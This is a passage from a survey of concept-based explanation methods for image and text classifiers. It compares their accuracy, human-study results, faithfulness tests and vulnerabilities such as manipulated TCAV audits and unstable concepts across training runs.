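| AG News | 91.0% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 63 | 18 |
| Legal clauses | 95.6% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.7% | 57 | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 92.7% | 68 | 14 |

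Most of the concepts that C3M and CB-LLM used were evidently unnecessary for accuracy. The exception is medical abstracts, where all three methods lost about five or six points. CT-CBM measures completeness against a version of itself with a side channel, not against the original classifier, so a "complete" set of concepts can still perform much worse than that classifier.

CT-CBM also detected its concepts more accurately. On AG News, its F1 score was 74.5%, compared with 68.8% for C3M and 56.0% for CB-LLM. Part of this advantage arises because its selection favors concepts that are easy to detect, while the other methods have to detect all of them. With the topics that CT-CBM finds by itself, the F1 score on AG News fell to 52.1%, although accuracy on the news categories was 91.1%. Since the model often gets the concepts wrong but still classifies most articles correctly, it can't be relying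 on those concepts in quite the way its explanation suggests.

Bhan and colleagues changed the word "stock" to "man" in a business story, and the model's prediction switched to sport. The concept explanation could confuse a reader, since it showed the story moving from "financial terms related to money" to "acronyms/initials". Bhan and colleagues conclude that the model misunderstood the concept. Another possibility is that the concept's name does not describe what its score measures.

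### Gated Concept Adapters: learning first, naming later

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reverses the order of the earlier methods. Its network first learns concept dimensions without names or concept labels, and the dimensions are named afterwards. This avoids forcing the network's information into a predefined list of concepts.

A text network processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A gated concept adapter is a small module attached to one of the network's layers. It turns each token's activations into a few dozen concept values, and a gate between 0 and 1 reduces the values that do not matter for that token. The module then takes a weighted average of each concept's values across the tokens. The final prediction uses only these averages, though the original network's layers still pass their full activations to one another.

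Extra terms in the training objective favour few active dimensions and penalise overlap between them. After training, an algorithm collects the phrases and texts with the strongest values for each dimension. Two language models propose names for the dimensions, and a third chooses between the names. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as descriptions of the collected phrases and texts, and warn that some are too broad or misleading.

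One of several versions trains the network and the adapters together. Another fine-tunes the network first and then freezes it, so that only the adapters and the final layer learn. The frozen version was more accurate in both tests that included it.

| Model | AG News: accuracy | 28 emotions: average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without adapters | 94.8% | 0.523 |
| Adapters, trained together | 94.4% | 0.459 |
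| Adapters on a frozen, fine-tuned network | 95.1% | 0.509 |

The bottleneck reduced performance only slightly on news, where the four classes are easy to tell apart. The emotion task was harder, and the jointly trained version's performance dropped most on rare emotions. On a large collection of online comments, the F1 score for toxic comments was 0.708 with adapters and 0.716 without.

### Removing important and random dimensions

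To find out whether the predictions depend on the concept dimensions, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten most important ones to zero and measured how much the probability of the label fell. They then removed the same number at random. The contribution of dimension $j$ in layer $\ell$ to the logit of class $k$ is

$$a_{k,\ell} \times c_{\ell,j} \times w_{k,j},$$

where $a_{k,\ell}$ is the weight of the layer, $c_{\ell,j}$ is the concept value and $w_{k,j}$ is the weight of the dimension for that class. With values of 0.5, 2 and 1.2, for example, the dimension adds 1.2 to the logit.

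For emotions, removing the ten dimensions with the largest contributions lowered the probability by 0.283 on average, while removing random dimensions lowered it by 0.001. The figures were 0.467 and 0.003 in the frozen version, and 0.347 and 0.003 for toxic comments.

These gaps are large, but the calculation almost guarantees them. If a dimension adds 1.2 to the logit, setting it to zero lowers the logit by roughly 1.2. Removing random dimensions has little effect because most are inactive. In the toxicity model, only about 22 were noticeably active on average. The test therefore confirms that a few dimensions account for most of the prediction, but it can't show that they correspond to anything a person would recognise.

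Another result on emotions supports this reading. A version with a single adapter on the last layer, trained without any of the terms that encourage clear concepts, had a gap of 0.479, larger than that of either main version. Ranjbar and colleagues agree that the gap alone does not measure interpretability.

The same applies to HI-Concept (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a post hoc method that looks for concepts with a high impact on a trained text classifier's predictions. In Ranjbar and colleagues' tests on AG News, its accuracy was 94.7% and its gap was 0.830, about twice that of the gated adapters. But ten of its dimensions accounted for 99.8% of all concept activity, so removing those ten left almost nothing. Its dimensions also overlapped much more, with an average correlation of 0.67, against about 0.2 for the adapters.

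The concept dimensions can be useful even without reliable names. Ranjbar and colleagues wanted to stop the toxicity model from treating the mere mention of a group, such as a religion, as a sign of toxicity. They trained a small set of multipliers for the dimensions and left almost everything else unchanged. Swapping one group for another in a comment then changed the logit by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45. However, the F1 score fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the model became worse at recognising toxic comments that mention a group.

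### Learning from a few examples

All the methods so far need enough labelled texts to train at least a linear layer. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, skip this training and predict the class from the similarity between a text and each concept. They report that their method, StructCBM, beats earlier bottlenecks with as few as ten training samples and performs about as well as large language models.

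Paper Notes' *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, an online summary of the paper, describes how this works. A language model writes two kinds of concept. Prototype concepts capture what the texts of one class have in common, and discriminative concepts capture what separates one class from another that resembles it. Each concept belongs to a fixed class, so there are no weights to learn. An embedding model first uses the prototypes to select a few likely classes, then uses the discriminative concepts to choose between them:

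$$s = \alpha s_{\text{prototype}} + (1-\alpha)s_{\text{discriminative}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.75 and an article about a football club's finances has prototype scores of 0.50 for sport and 0.52 for business. If the discriminative scores are 0.2 for sport and −0.2 for business, the totals are 0.425 and 0.34, so the method classifies the article as sport. The language model also rewrites concepts that lead to mistakes on the training texts, but it is not used in later predictions.

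Paper Notes reports 85.5% accuracy for StructCBM on AG News with ten examples per class, compared with 68.3% for CB-LLM and 79.0% for the language model DeepSeek with the same examples. On film reviews, StructCBM reached 83.9% and DeepSeek 96.3%, so the claim that they perform similarly does not hold for every task. The embedding of a short film review may contain too little information to compare with a concept, since a single "not" can reverse the review's meaning.

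### Comparing the methods on one dataset

Results on AG News are available for every method except the original version of C3M, for which the table uses Bhan and colleagues' rerun.

| Method | Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBM | GPT-4, from misclassified texts | At most 30 | 86.0% | 250 texts, GPT-4 |
| C3M | C3M procedure, labelled by Gemma | 41 | 90.1% | Full method on BERT |
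| CB-LLM | ChatGPT, a list for each class | 216 | 94.5% | Full method on RoBERTa |
| CT-CBM | Clustered topics named by Gemma | 12 | 91.1% | Full method on BERT |
| Gated Concept Adapters | Learned in training, named later | A set for each layer | 94.4–95.1% | 108,000 texts, RoBERTa |
| StructCBM | Language model, for classes and pairs of classes | A set for each class and pair | 85.5% | 10 texts per class |

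The accuracies are weak evidence of which source of concepts is best. CB-LLM reached 94.5% with RoBERTa and 216 concepts, but 90.0% in Bhan and colleagues' rerun with BERT and 41 concepts. Without any bottleneck, the difference was similar, with RoBERTa at 95.1% and BERT at 91.0%. Most of the gap between CB-LLM and CT-CBM in the table could therefore come from the underlying network. The number of concepts is a clearer difference, since a person can read all 12 of CT-CBM's concepts but is unlikely to read all 216 of CB-LLM's.

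## Do people recognise the concepts that are found?

Text concepts usually come with a name, so Ludan and colleagues could check TBM's concepts by reading them. Most concepts found in images have no name, so the user has to work out what some example pictures have in common. Several teams have tested whether people can do this, but with very different tasks, and a method can look excellent in one and poor in another.

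### Matching a region to a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 people. In each question, participants saw a highlighted region and chose which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to, with ten example pictures for each concept. For a police van, they might choose between pictures of wheels, windows, lettering, lights and road. Everyone answered 15 questions, five for each method.

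Elisha and colleagues repeated the design with 58 people to test ConEx. In both studies, participants also marked which concepts they found recognisable.

| Method | HU-MCD study: correct matches | HU-MCD study: recognisable | ConEx study: correct matches | ConEx study: recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 58% | 50% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 34% | 62% |
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | not tested | not tested |
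| ConEx | not tested | not tested | 72% | 70% |

People found half or more of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched only about a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that the MCD concepts of a class look very similar, so people can make sense of each one alone but can't tell them apart. The one- or two-word descriptions support this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical, descriptions of the same MCD concept had an average similarity of 0.41, and descriptions of different concepts in a class had 0.38. For HU-MCD, the figures were 0.49 and 0.28.

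The set-up may have contributed to the problem, because Grobrügge and colleagues made MCD produce at least five concepts for every class to keep the comparison fair. If MCD would otherwise have found only three or four in some classes, this rule could have made it split one concept into near-duplicates.

The pictures also differed, since HU-MCD and ConEx use precise outlines from SAM, while MCD draws blocky maps. An outlined wheel is easier to identify than a coarse patch that covers a wheel and some road, even if both represent the same concept in the classifier. Neither the HU-MCD study nor the ConEx study separated the quality of the concepts from the quality of the pictures. *FaCT*, which builds a sparse autoencoder into the classifier, used control groups in its user study to measure how a concept's presentation affects people's judgements. Studies of the SAM-based methods need a similar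 control.

The percentages are also hard to interpret as absolute scores. Participants in the HU-MCD study could choose up to three concepts or none. Someone guessing at random would include the right concept 20% of the time if they chose one, but 60% of the time if they chose three. Grobrügge and colleagues also excluded people who scored below 20%. Neither rule obviously favours HU-MCD, since people are most likely to choose several concepts when the concepts look alike.

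No study has compared HU-MCD with ConEx, and their scores of 70% and 72% do not show which is better. With 205 answers per method, HU-MCD's score has a margin of error of about six points. ACE scored 15 points higher in the ConEx study than in the HU-MCD study, which suggests the questions were not equally hard. HU-MCD beat ACE by 27 points and ConEx beat ACE by 14, but both beat MCD by 38 or 39 points.

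The significance tests in the ConEx study do not help much either. Elisha and colleagues report a p-value of 0.028 for the difference between ACE and MCD in correct matches, almost the same as the 0.029 in the HU-MCD study. But the difference in the ConEx study was twice as large and the study had more participants, so its p-value should normally have been far smaller.

The developers of the winning method ran each study, which is another reason for caution. Developers know their own method best and may unintentionally choose classes or settings that suit it. ICE's developers also ran the similar test in which people matched its concepts correctly 74% of the time.

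### Why ACE did so well in its own test

In the intruder test reported for ACE, people correctly picked the one image out of six that did not belong 99% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 17% in that test and 20% in the matching task, so the difference in chance rates can't explain the drop to 43% or 58% in the matching task.

The matching task requires a finer distinction than the intruder task. A person can find an intruder by noticing that five images resemble one another more than they resemble the sixth, without knowing how the concept differs from others in the same class.

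People's scores can depend on the type of question they are asked. ACE, for example, found three ocean concepts, for wavy, calm and shiny water. In an intruder question, it is easy to pick out a piece of a ship's hull from five patches of wavy water. But if someone has to match a patch of water to one of five sets, and three of them show water, they may have to guess among the three. Their expected score is then 33%, even though they recognise water every time.

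ACE's own test also used only the most typical segments of each cluster, while a region highlighted in another photograph can be less clear-cut.

Intruder tests can be hard. In CRAFT's version, laypeople identified the odd crop only 61% of the time with the original concepts. Readers need to know how similar the wrong answers were to the right one to compare two recognition scores.

### Choosing the most understandable explanation

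Sun and colleagues tested EAC by asking six graduate students in relevant fields to pick the explanation they found most understandable. The test used 200 photographs, each shown with eight explanations in random order, and three students judged each photograph. At least two of them agreed on 184 photographs, and they chose EAC for 137 of these (74%). The next most popular method, DeepLIFT, was chosen for 13.

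EAC's lead is large, but it was compared only with seven methods that highlight pixels or superpixels, not with methods like ACE or MCD that find concepts across a whole class. Six students from the field also poorly represent the people who would use such explanations.

Preferring one explanation to another also doesn't show that a person understands the classifier. In one example, EAC showed a complete train, while other methods showed scattered pixels, a fragment or the entire photograph. Most people would probably prefer the train even if the classifier had relied on the rails.

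Elisha and colleagues also asked participants to rate ConEx's lists of concepts from 1 to 10. The lists scored 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well they matched the class. Participants rated no other method for comparison. The score for matching the class is unsurprising, because a language model wrote the lists by describing the class.

### How many concepts people can use

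Even clear concepts can overwhelm people if an explanation contains too many of them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using 125 people and a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. The concepts were labels that people had given to objects and their parts, so the study measured the effect of the number of concepts, not the quality of concepts found by an algorithm.

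Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and ticked each concept they could find. The explanation was a weighted sum of the concepts, so in one example "bed" added 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", while "coffee table" subtracted 1.5. The screen updated the scores of four classes as participants ticked concepts, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

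| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts as the list grew. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32.

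For the concept groups, the last column gives the class with the highest score after people had ticked their concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which ticking exactly the correct concepts would give the model's prediction, so the shortfall of about 35 points came entirely from concepts that people missed or ticked wrongly. Concepts also had little advantage over example photographs. The gap was less than five points, while individual scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

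Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched the model's predictions more often. The most popular length was 16 concepts, with 33% of the votes, followed by 8 with 28% and 32 with 21%, while 64 received only 6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the evidence doesn't show a sharp limit at 32. Recognition fell between 8 and 16 concepts, and nobody had to use a list of 64. The limit is based mainly on the preferences of people with little experience of machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations.

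By this standard, a label-free CBM, which uses 25 to 35 weights per class, is close to the limit, and the original CBM for birds, with 112 attributes, is well beyond it. The limit might be lower for discovered concepts, since people have to interpret example pictures instead of reading a word, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test this.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

People can recognise every concept in an explanation and still learn nothing about how the classifier behaves. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which studies how the correctness of explanations affects people's predictions of a model, points out that an incorrect explanation can also give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. Such an explanation could get a perfect score in a matching task.

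The test by Colin and colleagues goes further by having people predict the classifier's answers on new images. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this test with 465 participants to compare concept-based methods. Its own method finds a few features in the last layer that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then looks for the image region that switches each feature off when blurred. The table gives the accuracy of people's predictions as a multiple of the accuracy without explanations.

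| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

On huskies and wolves, VisionLogic raised people's average accuracy from 68% to 85%, a statistically significant improvement over every other condition. On otters and beavers, people were already right 89% of the time without help, so no method could have raised accuracy by more than a factor of 1.12. None of the explanations helped with foxes, and none had in the earlier studies.

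In a study by CRAFT's developers, its concepts alone raised accuracy on huskies and wolves to 1.38 times the level without explanations, but in Geng and colleagues' study, people who saw CRAFT explanations did worse than people who saw none. Each team's results favoured its own method. Presentation may partly explain the difference, because Geng and colleagues showed the explanations from all three methods as boxes on the image to make the comparison fair. They also adapted the datasets.

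For text, Sun and colleagues (not the EAC team of the same name) tested ECO-Concept, their classifier that learns its own concepts during training. With its explanations, people predicted the model's output correctly 98% of the time on beer reviews and 87% on news, compared with 83% and 78% with ConceptSHAP. However, people saw an explanation of the same prediction they had to guess, so if it highlighted a concept about football in a news story, they could guess "sport" without understanding how the model works. Colin and colleagues' design avoids this problem by removing the explanations during the test.

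*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* does not promote a new method, which is an advantage. In one of its two studies, 104 laypeople played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck model, whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. With an accurate model, people who saw its concepts and advice chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the advice. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81% and 78%. Across both models, the improvement was barely statistically significant.

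The other study suggests that people may trust such models too much. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with the help of a model that was right on 70% of the images. Those who didn't change the concept scores agreed with the model 82% of the time. All twelve saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether the concepts caused this trust. In both studies, people had chosen the concepts, so the results may not apply to concepts found by an algorithm.

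### What would settle the question

A convincing study would be run by a team that had not developed any of the methods being compared. It would test HU-MCD, ConEx, ICE, CRAFT and VisionLogic on the same classifier and classes, including some classes that are hard to tell apart. One group of participants would see each method's own pictures, and another would see all the concepts in one common format, to show how much the outlines contribute. Both groups would do the matching and prediction tasks, and a control group would make predictions without explanations.

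The study would also have to be much larger than the earlier ones to detect small differences. If ConEx really were two points better than HU-MCD at matching, researchers would need about 8,000 answers per method for an 80% chance of detecting it, or roughly 1,600 people each giving five answers per method. To detect a ten-point difference, they would need only about 65 people.

Language models might make some of this testing easier. Because human studies are hard to run on a large scale, *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models that predict a classifier's output from its explanations. The language models ranked the explanation methods consistently, but people might rank them differently, since a long list of concepts can tire a human reader. Such tests could help researchers choose which methods to try on people.

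## Do the concepts account for the model's predictions?

High scores in a matching task are not evidence of faithfulness, so the HU-MCD, ConEx and EAC teams also ran insertion and deletion tests. Each team reports that its own method performed best, but the teams used different images, comparison methods and test rules.

### The published scores

Grobrügge and colleagues ran their tests on a ResNet-50, with 50 validation photographs from each of their ten ImageNet classes. They ranked the concepts in each photograph by their contribution to the logit, hid them (deletion) or revealed them (insertion) in that order, and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden. In both tests, HU-MCD did better than ACE and about as well as MCD or better. ACE did hardly better than a random order on insertion.

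Elisha and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from 100 random ImageNet classes and summarised each curve by the area under it. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. The last column measures how closely a concept's vector aligns with the direction that raises the logit of its class.

| Method | Concept insertion (higher is better) | Concept deletion (lower is better) | Match with class direction (higher is better) |
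|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 20.2 |
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 23.0 |
| ICE | 43.7 | 11.3 | 21.4 |

MCD ranks second in the first two columns and last in the third. A single vector may be a poor summary of an MCD concept, which can have dozens of directions.

ConEx also came first on two other convolutional networks and two vision transformers, but these results may not be independent confirmations. On the ResNet-50, the insertion scores of ACE, ICE and MCD are 87.7%, 85.4% and 94.1% of ConEx's score. On both transformers, the scores are much lower, but these percentages are the same to within a tenth of a point. Separate measurements on such different networks would rarely agree so closely. A shared scaling step might explain the match, and a replication could check this. Kumar and Ahuja left ICE and MCD out of their own test on a vision transformer because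 they considered both incompatible with it.

For EAC, Sun and colleagues measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. EAC scored 83.4 on ImageNet insertion. They call DeepLIFT the second-best method, with 75.2, but in their table LIME is second, with 76.6. (LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.) EAC's lead is therefore 6.8 points, not the 8.2 they state. On deletion, where lower is better, EAC scored 23.8, and DeepLIFT and LIME both scored 25.3.

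The deletion result is less certain than it looks. In a second experiment comparing different surrogates, EAC scored 12.5 on ImageNet deletion, about half its score in the main table. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is far larger than EAC's lead of 1.5 points. CRAFT, the only method in their comparison that finds concepts across a class, scored 60.4 on insertion.

### Why ACE looks worse in one study

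MCD beat ACE in both the HU-MCD and the ConEx study, but the size of the gap seems to differ. ACE was close to random in the HU-MCD study, but in the ConEx study it was only 3.3 points behind MCD and slightly ahead of ICE.

The results may not conflict, because Elisha and colleagues give no score for revealing concepts in a random order. If that had scored 43 in their test, ACE's 44.9 would be close to random there too. The area under the curve also makes the methods look more alike than they do early in the plot, because it includes the late stages, when most of the photograph is visible and almost any order gives good accuracy.

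The masks may also have contributed. Grobrügge and colleagues ran ACE as its developers designed it. Elisha and colleagues say they did too, but they also say that SAM generated the concept masks for each validation photograph. If ACE used SAM's outlines instead of its usual superpixels, it had better regions to reveal. The two studies also used different classes, and Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts present in at least 75% of the images.

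In both studies, as in MCD's own test, ACE was at a disadvantage because it ranked concepts once for the whole class. A jersey may be the most important concept for "basketball" in general but irrelevant in a photograph of a ball on an empty court. The disadvantage was the same in both studies, so it can't explain why their results differ, but it means neither study tested ACE's concepts separately from its ranking.

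### When part of a photograph is missing

Deletion tests are based on the assumption that a prediction changes because a concept has been removed. The prediction may also change because the network wasn't trained on photographs with holes in them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* calls this missingness bias and measures it by blacking out small squares. With half of each image hidden, a ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least relevant squares first. Once they had hidden a quarter of each image, most of the ResNet's new predictions were only weakly related to the original one.

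The researchers then ran a deletion test on four rankings of image regions. One came from applying LIME to the network itself, two from applying it to other networks, and one was random. On the ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because researchers can leave patches out instead of painting over them. On a transformer, the network's own explanation clearly did best and the random one had little effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples, in which transformers still classified images correctly with patches missing but a ResNet-50 did not.

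These experiments did not test concept-based methods. They don't invalidate the HU-MCD result, because HU-MCD's ranking clearly beat a random order in the same test, but they are a bigger problem for the ConEx and EAC scores, which have no random order to compare with.

Retraining a ResNet on images with half the squares missing removed most of the bias. But retraining produces a different network, as it did in the skin-cancer experiments with ACE. Layer-wise masking avoids retraining and should reduce the bias, although the network did not learn from images processed this way either.

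Another option is to remove concepts inside the network. Working with drone images of floods, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) switched feature maps off or on in order of importance and recorded the change in the logit (*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*). Rankings based on gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation worked well. Ranking the maps by how active they were was only slightly better than a random order, so a concept can be strongly present without being important. Kumar and Ahuja object that altered activations can be as far from what the network normally processes as altered images are.

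### Large segments and familiar masks

The size of the regions can also determine which method scores higher. Suppose a dog covers 40% of a photograph, and the probability of "dog" rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 as the dog is revealed. One method divides the photograph into five segments and reveals the whole dog first. Another divides it into ten equal superpixels and first reveals the four that make up the dog, one at a time. Both methods choose the same pixels, but after one region the probability is 0.9 for the first method and 0.225 for the second.

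If the curve counts steps, the first method reaches 0.9 after one step in five and scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

The second reaches 0.9 after four steps in ten and scores

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.72.$$

Both methods score 0.72 when the curve is plotted against the share of pixels. This is why Vielhaben and colleagues introduced such plots for MCD, and Grobrügge and colleagues adopted them.

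Sun and colleagues describe their test as inserting and deleting concepts one after another, which suggests they counted steps. EAC used SAM's segments, while its main rivals used superpixels, so some of EAC's lead on insertion could come from revealing a whole object in a single step. Running LIME on SAM's segments would show how much of the lead comes from the segments.

Counting pixels still leaves some comparisons unfair. A method that picks out an animal's small, distinctive head will beat one that must reveal the whole animal, even if both correctly identify the head as important.

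Scoring these methods with masks is also somewhat circular. EAC and ConEx both measure importance by hiding regions and recording the class probability, which is much the same as what the tests do. On ordinary pixel-level tests with a ResNet-50, ConEx's final map scored 59.1 for insertion, about one point more than the best saliency method. HU-MCD uses layer-wise masking both to compute its segments' activations and to hide the segments in the test, though it does not rank concepts by hiding them. The removal tests on text adapters were circular in much the same way.

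A good score on such a test shows that a method can predict how the network responds to masked photographs. If the network responds to the hole left by the mask, a mask-based explanation will predict that response correctly but still be wrong about how the network responds to the intact photograph.

### Comparing explanations with random ones

Kumar and Ahuja avoid masks altogether. Their measure, SURF, predicts the logits from the explanation in the simplest way available, by multiplying each concept's score by its importance and adding the results:

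$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}.$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ for class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. SURF converts the explanation's predicted logits into probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these and the model's probabilities. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2$. A separate score measures the error in the logits.

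To check their measure, SURF, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance. The perfect explanation consisted of the weights of the network's last layer, and its SURF error was 0. The error rose to 0.862 when the importance values were random, and to 0.883 when the directions were random too. ICE's fidelity measure gave a perfect score even with random importance values, because it rebuilds the activations without using them. One version of the ConceptSHAP measure recovered the model's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the completely random one.

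They then tested seven discovery methods, each with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The table shows six of the methods.

| Explanation | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
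| Random directions and importance | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. ICE nearly always matched the model's top class but got the other probabilities badly wrong. Matching the top class is a weak test, since even the explanation with random importance values matched it 97.5% of the time.

The verdict on CRAFT is too harsh because its Sobol indices have no sign and so shouldn't be expected to work as weights in a sum. MCD and HU-MCD reproduce the logit exactly if the leftover part is included, but SURF leaves it out because users can't interpret it. SURF therefore measures how much of the output a person could work out from the visible explanation. SURF also covers only the last layer, and the benchmark did not include ACE, ConEx or EAC.

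HU-MCD's advantage over MCD also depended on the number of concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when there were few concepts, but less faithful when there were more. Grobrügge and colleagues' deletion test did not show this reversal.

Averages can also hide differences between concepts. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masked parts of medical images and measured how well the change in each concept's score followed the masking. The results varied by concept. When a vision-language model supplied the scores, the correlations were generally weak for lesions and the optic disc. The paper recommends checking each concept separately.

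### Tests with known parts and concepts

Researchers can remove a concept from an artificial image without leaving a hole. FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, lets them redraw a bird without its beak, wings, feet, eyes or tail. The change in the logit shows how much the network relied on the missing part.

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx on 500 of these images from 50 classes. The three scores in the table run from 0 to 1. Completeness here means the explanation covers the parts the network needs and leaves out irrelevant ones. Correctness compares each part's importance with the change in the logit when that part is removed. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two classes highlight the parts that belong to each.

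| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Best saliency method on each measure | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

The correctness score is less impressive than it looks. It is calculated as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{\rho},$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rank correlation between importance and the change in the logit. An explanation unrelated to the network would therefore score 0.5, and ConEx's 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28. For the best saliency method, the correlation was 0.22.

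ConEx also received the five parts as its concepts, so this experiment tested how it assigns importance to concepts, not whether it can find the right ones. Elisha and colleagues did not run ACE, ICE or MCD on FunnyBirds. Yeh and colleagues' earlier experiment with artificial shapes did test concept discovery, but with only eight people per method.

Several benchmarks from 2026 offer more control. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) places 16 abstract patterns at random positions and sizes in an image. Six rules define three classes, and each rule involves eight patterns, four of which must be absent. *CENDRe* (2026) also treats absence as a concept, in artificial time series where the location of every pattern is known. Methods that look for visible segments, such as HU-MCD and ConEx, have no obvious way to represent a missing pattern. In *Measuring What Matters*,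 Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate datasets for concept bottleneck models and can vary the choice of concepts and the quality of their labels.

A network can learn something other than the rule behind the labels. If the rule requires both a circle and a stripe, and the two nearly always appear together, a network can label nearly every image correctly by detecting only the circle. An explanation that mentions only the circle would then describe the network accurately, even though it doesn't match the rule. Removing each pattern and measuring the change in the logit, as FunnyBirds does with body parts, avoids this problem.

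### Explanations that can be manipulated

Faithfulness matters most to auditors, who may not be able to trust the people supplying the model or the data. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that a TCAV result can be changed without changing the network. They altered each pixel of the concept images by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale to move the images' activations towards those of another concept. When they moved the activations of corgi photographs towards those of honeycomb textures, TCAV identified corgis as important for the class "honeycomb".

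Brown and Kvinge could also hide a real association. All the tested layers of two networks were sensitive to stripes when classifying zebras, but none appeared to be after the attack. They designed the changes using a third network, so an attacker would not need access to the network being audited. The strength of the attack varied with the class, concept and layer. They did not test automatically discovered concepts, but ACE ranks the concepts it finds with TCAV, so it may have the same weakness.

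Explanations can also be manipulated through the comparison images. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, argue that a CAV can depend strongly on the examples without the concept, which are rather arbitrary. Their attack pushes the sensitivities of chosen classes towards positive or negative values, though it works directly on activations and is meant as a worst case.

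A model's owner could also exploit masking. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier research in which a model behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that explanation methods create, which concealed its reliance on undesirable features in normal inputs.

### Concepts that change between runs

Discovered concepts can change even without an attacker, just as CAVs vary with the random images. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The similarity between runs was about 0.5, where 1 means identical concepts. The paper's own variant, which restricts the directions the autoencoder can learn, was about as stable as older methods such as NMF and rebuilt the activations equally well.

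The most prominent concepts seem to be much more stable. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compared five autoencoders with 4,096 concepts each. The concepts that contributed most to reconstructing the activations were nearly identical across runs, and almost all the instability came from concepts that contributed little. *CPG-PAD* (2026), which looks for concepts that reveal fake faces, such as paper edges and cut holes, found the same pattern across three seeds. The five best-matched concepts had an average similarity of 97.1%, compared with 84.4% for all fifteen and 5.5% for random directions.

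This is reassuring for anyone who wants a summary of the main concepts, but less so for someone looking for rare faults. A concept that appears in few images contributes little to reconstructing the activations overall, but it may determine the prediction for those images.

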